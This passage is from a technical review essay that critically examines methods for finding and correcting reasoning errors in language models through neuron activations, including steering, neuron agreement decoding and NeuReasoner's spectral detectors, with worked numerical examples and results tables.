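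All of these results come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token and so produces one answer per problem. Dong, Yan and colleagues also tested a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model with the random sampling that Qwen recommends, running each problem four times. With greedy decoding, the gains had been two problems on the 2024 AIME and three on the 2025 AIME. With sampling, the average gain was about one percentage point on each exam, with 57 of 92 attempts correct instead of 56 in 2024, and 67 of 88 instead of 66 in 2025.

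The strongest reason to doubt the headline gain is that a small shift in activations can change an early token, after which a model using greedy decoding writes a completely different trace. On a problem that the model solves about half the time, a new trace will often be right whatever caused the change. In one published example, the unsteered model derives a formula for a diagonal of a rhombus but doesn't check that the rhombus's corners lie on a given curve, and answers 80. The steered model checks this condition and correctly answers 480. Dong, Yan and colleagues conclude that the steering vector encodes signals related to "constraint satisfaction", but a single corrected answer could also be due to chance.

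### Ratios instead of differences

Tang, Zhou and colleagues had already compared good and bad traces in a different way in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis* (2025). They sampled several traces for each problem in the MATH training set and sorted them by final answer. They checked the traces by hand and removed those that reached the right answer through faulty steps. The "good" group is therefore a better sample of sound reasoning than one selected by final answer alone.

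For each neuron they calculated a ratio:

r = activation strength in good traces / activation strength in bad traces

They calculated strength from squared activations, so the sign of an activation has no effect. They kept neurons whose ratio was in the top 10% and above a fixed threshold of about 1.15. Using a ratio puts neurons from different layers on the same scale, even though activations vary a lot between layers. Because the threshold is above 1, every chosen neuron is more active in good traces. The method can't find a neuron that becomes active when something has gone wrong, because its ratio would be below 1.

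Three made-up neurons show how far this method and AdaRAS can disagree.

| Neuron | Good traces | Bad traces | AdaRAS | Ratio method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | steady at 5 | steady at 3 | drops it (same sign) | keeps it (r = 1.67) |
| B | size about 4, mean +0.2 | size about 4, mean −0.1 | passes the filter (S = 0.3) | drops it (r = 1.00) |
| C | size about 4, mean 0 | size about 3, mean 0 | drops it (S = 0) | keeps it (r = 1.33) |

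The methods differ on all three. Both papers call the neurons they select "reasoning-critical", but they use the term differently, and there is no reason to expect the two sets to overlap much.

Tang and colleagues tested the neurons they had identified by multiplying the activations by 1.1 while the model solved new problems. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the MATH test set rose from 47.71% to 50.11%, and four other models gained between 1.9 and 2.5 percentage points. Dong, Yan and colleagues describe this method's gains as limited, and they are much smaller than 13 points. But the MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so Llama 3.2 3B answered about 120 more problems correctly, compared with three more for AdaRAS on the 2024 AIME.

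Setting the same neurons to zero made the model fail at almost all the mathematics, while zeroing random neurons did little harm. This shows that the model needs these neurons to do mathematics, but not that they are related to its mistakes.

Many of the neurons seem to follow the subject matter. Tang and colleagues repeated the selection for each of the seven branches of mathematics in the test, then checked which words are promoted by the output vectors of neurons that appeared for only one branch. One geometry neuron promotes "radius" and another "sphere", and a neuron for counting and probability promotes "percentage". Suppressing the neurons for counting and probability cut accuracy in that branch by 54%. A neuron that promotes "radius" might be more active in good traces because they mention the radius more often, for example when the correct method needs it and the incorrect one doesn't.

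### Guarding against lucky answers

Sorting traces by final answer counts lucky guesses as good reasoning. The problem is worse with multiple-choice questions, where random guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with NeuronLLM, a method that presents each question three times, with the answer options in a different order each time.

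Shuffling the answer options helps because some neurons favour a particular letter, whichever answer it labels. Suppose a neuron pushes the model towards option B, scoring +0.3 when B is correct and −0.1 when it is wrong. Over three versions of a question, with B correct in only one, its total is 0.1. A neuron that adds 0.2 to the correct answer wherever it appears has a total of 0.6. In the version where B is correct, however, the neuron that favours B would rank higher.

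The score itself is an attribution score. Li, Pang and colleagues start with the probability of the correct letter as a share of the four options:

F = P(correct letter) / [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)]

The division matters when a neuron makes every option more likely. Suppose the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.2 and the other three 0.1 each, with the rest going to other tokens. A neuron that doubles all four probabilities raises the correct letter's probability to 0.4, but its share of the four letters' total stays at 40%, so the neuron gets no credit. Earlier methods that used only the probability of the correct answer would have counted the neuron as helpful.

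They estimate each neuron's effect on F with integrated gradients, using 16 steps from an activation of zero to its actual value, then add up the results for each question's three versions. For each of five sample questions, they label the 5,000 neurons with the highest totals good and the 5,000 with the lowest bad. They discard any neuron that is good for one question and bad for another, then take the 100 best and the 100 worst over all five.

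"Good" and "bad" here refer to a neuron's estimated effect on the correct option. Unlike AdaRAS, NeuronLLM does not compare the neuron's activity in successful and failed attempts. The three versions provide a check on consistency, but the score does not measure context dependence because the comparison value is zero.

CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, is the closest of the study's four tasks to reasoning. Changing 100 neurons in total, by doubling the activations of good ones and zeroing bad ones, raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 56% to about 61%. Doing the reverse cut it to about 28%, close to chance. Li, Pang and colleagues also counted how many questions the model got right in at least two of the three versions, a stricter test that a guesser would pass about 16% of the time. The first change raised this count from 50 to 64 out of 100.

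The increases are less certain than the decreases. For each result, the researchers tried eleven mixes of good and bad neurons and reported the best one. With 100 test questions, choosing the best of eleven can by itself produce a gain of a few points, though not a fall from 56% to 28%. Making a model worse is also generally easier than making it better.

The same neuron can be good for one task and bad for another. In Llama 2 7B, changes that improved performance on commonsense questions made the model worse at judging the sentiment of film reviews, and vice versa. A list of good neurons therefore applies only to a particular kind of question.

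### Is context dependence more useful than raw activation?

The most direct test would score every neuron in one set of traces both by how active it is and by how much its activity changes with context. It would then compare how well the two scores identify wrong answers to questions not used to choose the neurons. No published study appears to have done this. The AdaRAS ablations compare neurons chosen by mean difference with random neurons and with neurons chosen by a probe, but they never steer the most active neurons. They therefore can't show whether mean difference is a better way to choose neurons than raw activation.

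Tang and colleagues come closest, with a steering test. They selected equal numbers of neurons by several methods, multiplied the neurons' activations by 1.1 and measured accuracy (in per cent) on the MATH test set. The "most active" neurons are those with the highest average activation in good traces.

| Model | Unchanged | Random | Most active | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.74 | 28.57 | 27.78 | 31.28 |
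| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.71 | 47.35 | 47.34 | 50.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.20 | 47.43 | 47.83 | 50.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.59 | 14.61 | 13.65 | 17.03 |
| Qwen Math 2.5 | 75.05 | 75.00 | 74.87 | 76.91 |

In every model, amplifying the neurons chosen by ratio worked better than amplifying the most active ones, by 2.0 to 3.5 points. Amplifying the most active neurons was slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged. Many neurons with high ratios were not among the most active, especially in the middle layers.

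The comparison is flawed because multiplying activations by 1.1 changes large ones more. An activation of 5 rises by 0.5, but an activation of 0.5 rises by only 0.05. Intervening on the most active neurons may have given worse results because it disturbed them more, not because they were the wrong ones to choose. Shifting activations in both groups by the same amount would separate these explanations.

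Contrasting good and bad traces is also not enough by itself. Tang and colleagues adapted an existing method, MathNeuro, to select neurons that are active in good traces but not in bad ones. It raised accuracy by less than one point in four models and lowered it slightly in the fifth. The ratio's advantage therefore depends on how it measures the contrast.

NeuronLLM also tested the 100 most active neurons. Zeroing or doubling them did not change the accuracy of Llama 2 7B or 13B on the commonsense questions at all. A small intervention can't explain this, because the test altered some of the largest activations in each model. The result is good evidence against ranking neurons by activation alone. NeuronLLM's own score uses a gradient as well as the activation, and the result leaves open whether a difference between contexts would work as well as the gradient.

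A more recent result shows that raw activation is sometimes useful. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by their mean activation at the end of the prompt, separately for each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They multiplied the activations of the top 100 neurons in a layer by 1.5 and those of the next 400 by 1.2. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 31.56% to 32.92%.

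This gain is small for a test of about 2,400 questions, and results across subjects ranged from +5.3 points in chemistry to −5.0 in philosophy. The method also used more than raw activation to choose neurons. Pan and colleagues first tried the change in each layer separately and kept only the 21 layers where it improved accuracy on a validation set. Ranking neurons within a subject also adds some context, because a neuron that is highly active for chemistry may not be for law. However, the researchers found that many of the top neurons were the same across subjects.

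They then trained a small network to set how much to amplify each neuron, based on the model's activations on each question. The same model reached 38.37% with this network, well above its result with fixed amplification. The training rewarded correct answers, so the improvement comes from learning as well as from adapting to context.

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, also compare changes with raw values, but they measure changes between layers. For each token, they subtract the residual stream vector at one layer from the vector at the next, and train a classifier on the sequence of differences. The subtraction is meant to cancel out anything that stays the same from layer to layer, such as the token's identity. Their classifier distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than probes on raw activations, including on datasets it had not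 been trained on.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the subtraction, because the classifier on differences was a recurrent network that processed every token and every layer, while the probes were linear and used one layer. A fair comparison would require training the same recurrent network on the raw activations. Damirchi and colleagues also tried simple summaries, such as the size of the change at each layer, but none predicted correctness consistently across datasets. The incorrect answers were candidates supplied to the model rather than errors from its own reasoning.

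In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B Base worked examples that followed a false rule, such as a piece of pseudoscience, and then a question whose true answer contradicted the rule. For each neuron in the last 12 layers, they measured how much its activation rose when the examples were present and whether its output favoured the false answer. They chose neurons using 486 false theories and tested them on another 209, a safeguard that several of these studies lack.

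Replacing the activations of the top 5, 20 and 50 neurons with their values from the prompt without examples shifted the model towards the true answer by 0.024, 0.047 and 0.069. Doing the same with random neurons matched by layer produced shifts near zero. The shifts for the top neurons are small, and the experiment did not test the most active neurons as a comparison. That test would be easy to add because the experiment already has fixed prompts, held-out questions and a measure of the effect on a specific wrong answer.

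## Does agreement between repeated attempts reveal wrong answers?

Unlike comparing correct traces with incorrect ones, majority voting doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. The researcher samples many answers to the same question and takes the most common one, assuming that wrong answers tend to differ from each other while correct answers match. Voting only works when answers can match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters do. Two correct computer programs are rarely identical, so a vote between them has no clear winner.

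In October 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed neuron agreement decoding, which compares the neurons active during each attempt instead of its final answer.

### From an answer to a set of neurons

At each token, the method scores every neuron as described earlier, multiplying Swish(g) by the neuron's direct effect on the token the model is writing. It then keeps roughly the 500 highest-scoring neurons for that token. An attempt's set contains every neuron kept at least once. A neuron kept at one token counts as much as one kept at a thousand, and the set doesn't record when either was active.

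The similarity between two attempts is the Jaccard index of their sets:

J(A, B) = number of neurons in both sets / number of neurons in at least one set

Suppose a model tries the pencil problem three times. The right answer is 370.

| Attempt | Answer | Active neurons | Number active | Average similarity to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.45 |
| B | 370 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.44 |
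| C | 360 | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | 0.13 |

A and B share three of the four neurons that appear in either set, so their similarity is 0.75. A and C share one of seven (0.14), and B and C share one of eight (0.125). A has the highest average similarity to the other two, so the method returns A's answer without using the content of any of the three answers.

This is the "medoid" version. The kNN version considers only an attempt's nearest neighbours, and a third uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and sets isolated points aside. The simplest version, MinAct, ignores similarity and picks the attempt with the fewest active neurons, which here is also A.

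None of the versions compares texts directly, but the wording still affects all of them because a neuron's score depends on the token the model writes. Two attempts with the same wording will share neurons for that reason alone.

### Does it choose better than a vote?

Chen and colleagues based the method on two observations. Correct attempts at a question tended to activate similar sets of neurons, while incorrect ones lay at the edges of the clusters. Correct attempts also activated fewer distinct neurons.

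They sampled 64 attempts per question from two versions of Qwen3-4B and from R1-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model and test | Average attempt | Majority vote | kNN | Medoid | DBSCAN | MinAct |
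|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Thinking, AIME | 74.6 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 85.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, AIME | 70.6 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct, AIME | 51.7 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking, GPQA | 66.3 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 58.1 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 61.1 | 60.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct, GPQA | 59.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

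The neuron-based versions beat the average attempt in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the sets carry information about correctness. The claim that they match majority voting is overstated, because they beat it only once, by a single question, tied five times and lost 18 times. For the Instruct model on the AIME, voting solved 40 problems and kNN solved 33.

The case for the method therefore rests mainly on programming, where voting is unavailable. Chen and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms the average attempt on programming tasks, but in their detailed results for three sets of these tasks, its four versions beat the average in only 18 of 36 comparisons. They also did not compare the method with ranking attempts by the model's confidence in its tokens, as is done in *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

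Voting can also be combined with a measure of internal similarity. In *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) grouped attempts by their final answer and scored each group by its size and by how similar the model's residual stream vectors were just before it gave the answer. On multiple-choice questions where the attempts disagreed, the average gain over majority voting ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points across four models.

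They then replaced the internal vectors with a second model's judgement of whether the written explanations agreed, which gained between 0.6 and 1.1 points. Most of the benefit was therefore available from the text, and using the internal vectors added less than one point.

### Counting active neurons

MinAct counts the active neurons in each attempt and picks the attempt with the fewest, without otherwise comparing them. When Chen and colleagues picked the attempt with the most active neurons instead, accuracy fell clearly in mathematics and science. In programming the difference was much smaller, and sometimes picking the most active attempt worked better. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because programs draw on a wider range of knowledge and a programming task often has several valid solutions.

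The count separated correct from incorrect attempts best when it included every neuron listed at any token. Keeping only the strongest few thousand over the whole attempt made the separation weaker, so the signal comes partly from neurons with modest scores. A longer attempt can add more of these neurons, and *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that incorrect answers from Qwen3-8B tend to be longer.

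In *Neuron-Aware Data Selection for Annotation-Free LLM Self-Distillation*, Chen and Li (2026) used a similar count to compare questions instead of attempts. They ran Qwen3-4B-Thinking on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. In all four subjects, the model was more often wrong on questions that activated more neurons. On the 20% of training questions with the lowest counts, its accuracy was between 92% and 99%, compared with 71% to 80% on all test questions.

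This is a large difference, but a hard question could produce both a high count and a wrong answer. A count that tracks only difficulty would help decide which questions to check, but not which attempt at the same question to choose. Chen and Li leave open how the count relates to difficulty, length and the model's uncertainty about its next token. They also tried using the count to select questions for further training, but neither the fifth of questions with the lowest counts nor the fifth with the highest gave consistently better results.

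### Stopping after 32 tokens

The sets of neurons begin to differ early in an attempt. In the early-stopping variant, Chen and colleagues generate only the first 32 tokens of each of the 64 attempts, use the neurons active so far to choose one attempt, and have the model finish only that one. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the AIME, this cut the total tokens generated from 55.2 million to 1.3 million. Token savings on the AIME and GPQA were around 98%.

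Most of this saving comes from finishing only one attempt in 64, not from measuring neurons. Doing so avoids about 98% of the tokens, however the attempt is chosen. The fair comparison is with generating a single attempt, which uses slightly fewer tokens than the early-stopping variant and has the accuracy of the average attempt.

By that standard, the variant does well on the AIME. MinAct solved 131 of 180 problems across the three models, and the other three versions each solved 127 or 128. Picking attempts at random would solve about 118, with a standard deviation of at most about 6, so luck is unlikely to explain MinAct's result, although it is the best of four versions. Longer answers can't explain it either, because every attempt stops at the same length. On GPQA, the variant beat the average attempt in only four of 12 comparisons.

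Waiting for more tokens did not reliably help. With kNN, accuracy on the AIME was 86.7% when stopping at token 4,096 and 85.0% when using the complete attempts. Chen and colleagues suggest that later tokens add noise, but the two results differ by only one problem.

Choosing early is a slightly older idea. In *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wait until no two attempts are identical, then compare the attempts using summaries of the model's internal vectors over the next 20 tokens and finish only the one closest to the others. This reduced the memory needed during generation by over 90% but the running time by only about half. Because attempts run in parallel, dropping 63 of the 64 reduces running time much less than it reduces the number of tokens generated.

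Stopping early can also mean ending a single trace once it needs no further reasoning. In *NEAT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that promote the model's end-of-reasoning marker and are most active late in a trace. When these neurons' activations resemble the pattern normally seen at the end, NEAT ends the reasoning. When the resemblance is weaker, it blocks words that start another round of checking. The models wrote 22% to 28% fewer tokens with nearly unchanged accuracy. These neurons indicate that the model is about to finish, whether its answer is right or wrong.

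### A suspect attempt, but no step or neuron

The success of the 32-token variant counts against using agreement to find mistakes. Thirty-two tokens are only about two sentences, so the neurons can't be reacting to a calculation that goes wrong a thousand tokens later. They may instead reflect the approach the model has chosen or how it has understood the question, either of which could make a later mistake more likely.

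Using the whole attempt doesn't solve the problem, because the set doesn't record when each neuron was active. In the example, attempt C would have the same set whether neuron 5 was active at the faulty multiplication or in the opening sentence.

The set doesn't identify the responsible neurons either. Neurons 5 to 8 appear only in C, but they may simply have responded to the wrong number or to a phrase unique to C. Neuron agreement decoding includes no intervention to test whether they caused the error. It identifies C as the suspect attempt, but not the faulty step or its cause.

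### When most attempts share a mistake

Now suppose that A and B both miscalculated 17 × 4 and answered 360, while C was right. If the sets of neurons are the same as before, the method still returns A and marks C, the only correct attempt, as the suspect, because it doesn't check whether the answers are correct.

For larger samples, let q be the share of correct attempts, and suppose all the others make the same mistake. Write s_c for the average similarity between two correct attempts, s_w for that between two wrong ones, and d for that between a correct and a wrong one. With many attempts, the medoid version picks a correct one only if

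q × (s_c − d) > (1 − q) × (s_w − d)

If each group is equally uniform, the larger group wins, as in a vote. A correct minority can win only by being more uniform. With 40% of attempts correct, (s_c − d) must be more than 1.5 times (s_w − d). The kNN version depends less on group size, but it can fail when a model repeats a mistake in almost the same words, because those attempts form a very tight cluster. The comparison with voting suggests that neuron agreement seldom selects the correct answer when most attempts are wrong, or at least that it loses as many questions as it gains.

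Repeated attempts give the same wrong answer often enough to matter. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied short factual questions and called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Larger Qwen and Llama models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, but fewer errors that varied between samples.

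Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, detected errors that varied between attempts with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, where all the answers agree, it scored 0.36 to 0.54, which is no better than guessing. Probes trained on the model's internal vectors, using answers labelled right or wrong, still reached 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors. The vectors therefore contain some trace of the error even when all the answers agree, but the probes needed labelled answers to find it.

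Agreement can be misleading on harder questions too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. In 77% of cases on GPQA, the full-sized GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. These are older models, and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys. But the errors were not random, because for 28% of the questions every student who ran GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer, despite writing different prompts.

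Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same for only 56% of questions. Fifty samples with the options in one order can therefore all share the same bias toward an option's position.

Avoiding a mistake that repeated attempts share requires information from outside those attempts. One source is attempts at other problems, labelled as correct or incorrect. *CLUE* (2025) compares the model's internal vectors in each new attempt with those from the labelled ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a vote among the 16 attempts that CLUE ranked highest solved 21 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, compared with 17 for a vote among all 64 attempts.

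A second model can also help detect wrong answers. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and added a probe on the second model's internal vectors, which raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. This works best when the two models tend to make different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Ding found more overlap on GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong, about twice as often as expected by chance.

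## Can changes in activity over time show which step went wrong?

To find the step that went wrong, a method has to record when each neuron was active. Neuron agreement decoding does not do this. NeuReasoner, which Dong, Jiang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, looks for patterns in a neuron's activation over time that accompany failures. When it detects one, it interrupts the model to make it check its work.

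### Three kinds of failure

NeuReasoner distinguishes between errors within a step, loops and overthinking. An error within a step is a wrong calculation, such as 17 × 4 = 58 in the pencil problem, or an invalid deduction. Only this kind of error has a faulty step to find. In a loop, the model switches between similar approaches without making progress. Overthinking means writing far more than an easy question needs.

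Dong, Jiang and colleagues classified the failures of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH problems. Errors within a step made up 43.5%, loops 26.1%, overthinking 21.7% and other failures 8.7%. These percentages match 10, 6, 5 and 2 cases out of 23, so the sample may have been very small.

### Choosing what to monitor

NeuReasoner monitors only the model's middle layer. It chooses components there with DePass, an algorithm that splits the model's internal vector at each token into parts, each coming from one neuron or attention head. The attribution score of component c at token t is

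φ(c, t) = w · h(t, c)

where h(t, c) is the part that comes from c, and w is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of the token it wrote. A high score means that c pushed the model towards that token. For an error within a step, NeuReasoner keeps the components that rank among the top k at every token of the faulty step.

Suppose k is 3, and these are the top neurons at three tokens of the faulty multiplication.

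| Token | Top three neurons |
|---|---|
| 4 | 7, 12, 40 |
| = | 7, 12, 31 |
| 58 | 7, 12, 90 |

NeuReasoner would keep neurons 7 and 12 and drop neuron 90, the only one of the three that contributed specifically to the wrong number. Neurons 7 and 12 may contribute just as much to every token of a sound step, but the selection can't detect this because it uses only faulty steps. It may therefore favour neurons that are active everywhere and carry no information about mistakes.

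The researchers then compare failed steps with sound ones. They pause the model after each step and ask GPT-5 whether the step contains a failure. If it does, they go back to the end of the previous step and sample again. The two continuations follow the same text, so they are much closer to a true contrastive pair than the whole traces in AdaRAS. For overthinking, the researchers instead compare an easy question with a hard one.

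Almost all the components selected for errors within a step were MLP neurons, while almost all those selected for loops were attention heads. Dong, Jiang and colleagues call both "neurons", but their results on loops are mainly about attention. In their example signals, activity spikes during a faulty step and rises and falls periodically during a loop. It drops suddenly after the first few steps on an easy question and stays high on a hard one.

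### Turning a signal into frequencies

To describe these patterns with numbers, NeuReasoner takes the absolute value of the activation at each token in a window and subtracts the window's average. A Fourier transform then expresses the result as a sum of waves that complete one, two, three or more cycles within the window. The power at each frequency is the squared size of its wave. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the power spreads over the frequencies:

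H = −(Σ p_f × log p_f) / log n

Here p_f is the share of the power at frequency f, and n is the number of frequencies. H is 0 if a single frequency has all the power and 1 if every frequency has the same amount.

A window of eight tokens has four frequencies, from one to four cycles per window. Take a neuron with activations 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3. Subtracting the average of 2 leaves −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, which is a wave with four cycles. That frequency has a share of 1 and the others have 0. Since log 1 is 0, H is 0.

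For the single spike 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, subtracting the average of 1 leaves 7 at the spike and −1 everywhere else. All four frequencies have the same power, because a spike is a sum of waves that peak together at one point and largely cancel elsewhere. Each frequency's share is 1/4, so H = −4 × (1/4) × log(1/4) / log 4 = 1.

A perfectly regular loop would therefore have low entropy, and an isolated spike would have high entropy. Other signals are harder to classify. The table also includes a neuron whose activity rises once and stays at its new level.

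| Activations | Largest share at one frequency | High-frequency share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The third neuron's activity doesn't repeat, but its entropy and largest share are closer to those of the periodic signal than to those of the spike. Random flickering can be mistaken for a spike, because it also spreads its power over many frequencies and so has high entropy.

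The detector for errors within a step uses entropy, the high-frequency share and the logarithm of total power. By the paper's definition, three of the four frequencies here count as high, and the alternating neuron has a larger high-frequency share than the spike. Total power is more useful here because it is four times as large for the spike. The loop detector uses entropy and the largest share, and the overthinking detector uses entropy and the low-frequency share.

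These features leave out two kinds of information. One is the sign of the activation, so a neuron that alternates between 4 and −4 appears constant.

The features also don't record where in the window the spike occurred. Moving the 8 to any other place leaves them all unchanged. They can show that a spike occurred in the last two, four or eight steps, but not at which step. The window moves forward as the model writes, so the time of the first alarm narrows down the location. However, Dong, Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the alarm comes at the faulty step.

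### How accurate are the detectors?

Each detector is a small three-layer network that turns the features into a probability of failure. The table shows each detector's accuracy and its recall, which is the share of failures it detects. The last column is calculated from these two numbers.

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error within a step | 87.1% | 84.8% | 11–13% |
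| Loop | 86.2% | 93.6% | 14–21% |
| Overthinking | 94.4% | 95.1% | about 6% |

If s is the share of test samples that are failures, then

accuracy = s × recall + (1 − s) × (1 − false alarm rate)

For errors within a step, the false alarm rate is 10.6% if half the samples are failures, and it approaches 12.9% as the share of failures falls towards zero. Roughly one in eight or nine sound samples would therefore trigger an alarm, which matters because most steps in a typical trace are sound.

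The detectors also had little training data. Dong, Jiang and colleagues say that about 20 labelled traces are enough because they yield some 5,000 token-level samples. But the windows for neighbouring tokens overlap almost completely, so the samples are far from independent. The published margins of error, mostly about one percentage point, are close to what 1,000 independent samples would give, and are probably too narrow. The researchers also split their data at random, so tokens from one trace may have ended up in both the training and test sets, a weakness shared by the AdaRAS probes.

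GPT-5 produced the labels from the text alone, and it can make mistakes. Its instructions for errors within a step list wrong arithmetic, invalid conclusions, invented values and missing cases. For loops, the instructions require at least three consecutive paragraphs without progress. Because the detectors learn to reproduce GPT-5's judgement of the text, the natural comparison is with a small detector that also reads the text.

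Such a detector might be good at detecting loops. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) counted clusters of backtracking in written traces for the 2024 AIME. Wrong traces had about 3.9 clusters with several reversals each, and correct ones had about 1.2. Trace length alone was a reasonable predictor of correctness, but it didn't account for the whole difference.

### From an alarm to a correction

When a detector finds an error or a loop, NeuReasoner inserts a special token into the text. The model has been fine-tuned to respond to this token by diagnosing and correcting the problem. For the training data, GPT-5 rewrote worked solutions from a public set of 17,000. In some, it added an error after the first few steps, followed by the special token, a quotation of the incorrect passage, an explanation and a corrected solution. In others, it added three to five paragraphs of unproductive attempts,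 followed by a summary and a different approach.

The template for errors indicates only that a mistake occurred a few steps back, so the model must reread what it wrote to find and quote the passage. The exact location in the corrected text therefore comes from this rereading, and the neurons only signal that there is an error.

NeuReasoner addresses overthinking without fine-tuning. If the first few steps suggest that a question is easy, it inserts the sentence "Okay, I have finished thinking", and the model then answers.

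Removing the detectors shows how much of the benefit comes from fine-tuning alone. The table gives accuracy (%) and average token count on MATH-500 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, both trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Version | Qwen accuracy | Qwen tokens | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.3 | 2,337 | 94.1 | 2,433 |
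| No detectors | 93.5 | 2,469 | 94.2 | 2,523 |
| No error detector | 94.5 | 1,412 | 95.9 | 1,293 |
| No loop detector | 94.7 | 1,434 | 96.3 | 1,334 |
| No overthinking detector | 95.8 | 2,389 | 96.3 | 2,476 |
| Full NeuReasoner | 96.3 | 1,318 | 96.8 | 1,125 |

If the version without detectors is the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning alone added only 0.1 to 0.2 points. This may be partly because the training also rewards the model for reproducing the deliberately wrong steps. The remaining 2.6 to 2.8 points appeared only when the detectors could interrupt the model. The error detector added 1.8 points for Qwen (about nine more correct answers out of 500) and 0.9 for Llama (about five more).

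Most of the reduction in length came from the overthinking detector. Without it, the model wrote almost as much as with no detectors. The large token savings are therefore mainly evidence that NeuReasoner can recognise easy questions, not that it can find errors.

The same separation isn't possible on GPQA because the published figures are inconsistent. Dong, Jiang and colleagues report 62.3% for the full Qwen system in their main results but 66.2% in the ablation. Within the ablation, adding the detectors raised accuracy by 2.3 points for Qwen and 1.9 for Llama.

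These experiments don't show whether the alarms came at the right time. The special token makes the model look for a mistake, and an extra check might help at any step. The obvious control is to insert the same tokens equally often but at random steps. The paper and its appendices don't report this control, or any tests of randomly chosen neurons or a detector that reads only the text.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues report a result in their appendices that suggests precise timing may matter little. On MATH-500, the Qwen system's accuracy was 96.0% when the error detector used a window of two steps, 96.3% with four and 96.2% with eight. A longer window locates the error less precisely, but it didn't make the corrections noticeably less successful.

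Across six models and six benchmarks, the full system improved on the original models by 0.3 to 7.8 points. The largest gain, which the abstract gives as 27%, was from 28.9% to 36.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 2025 AIME. The paper reports averages over five runs, but its AIME percentages fit three runs of the 30 problems, which would mean 33 correct answers in 90 attempts instead of 26. The same model's improvement on MATH-500, from 86.2% to 91.2%, is firmer evidence because it amounts to about 25 more correct answers per run. These results show that the whole system works better than the original model, but they don't measure how well it locates errors.

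### Flagging a single token

*Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that tried to locate errors more precisely, at individual tokens. The Hopfieldian view is an approach in neuroscience that explains thinking through the activity of whole populations of neurons instead of connections between individual ones, so the method uses the model's full internal vectors.

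The researchers gave a model 128 questions, each with and without an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". For each of the last five layers, they subtracted the vector at the end of the plain prompt from the vector at the end of the prompt with the instruction. They then took the main direction along which these differences vary, R_k for layer k. As the model writes its answer, each token i gets a score:

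score(i) = average over layers of (h_k(i) · R_k) − δ

Here h_k(i) is the vector in layer k after token i, and δ is a threshold, which they set to 10. The method flags a token if the score drops from zero or above to below zero at that token. If the scores were 2, 1, −1, −3 and 2, it would flag only the third token. It would miss a second mistake at the fourth token because the score was already negative.

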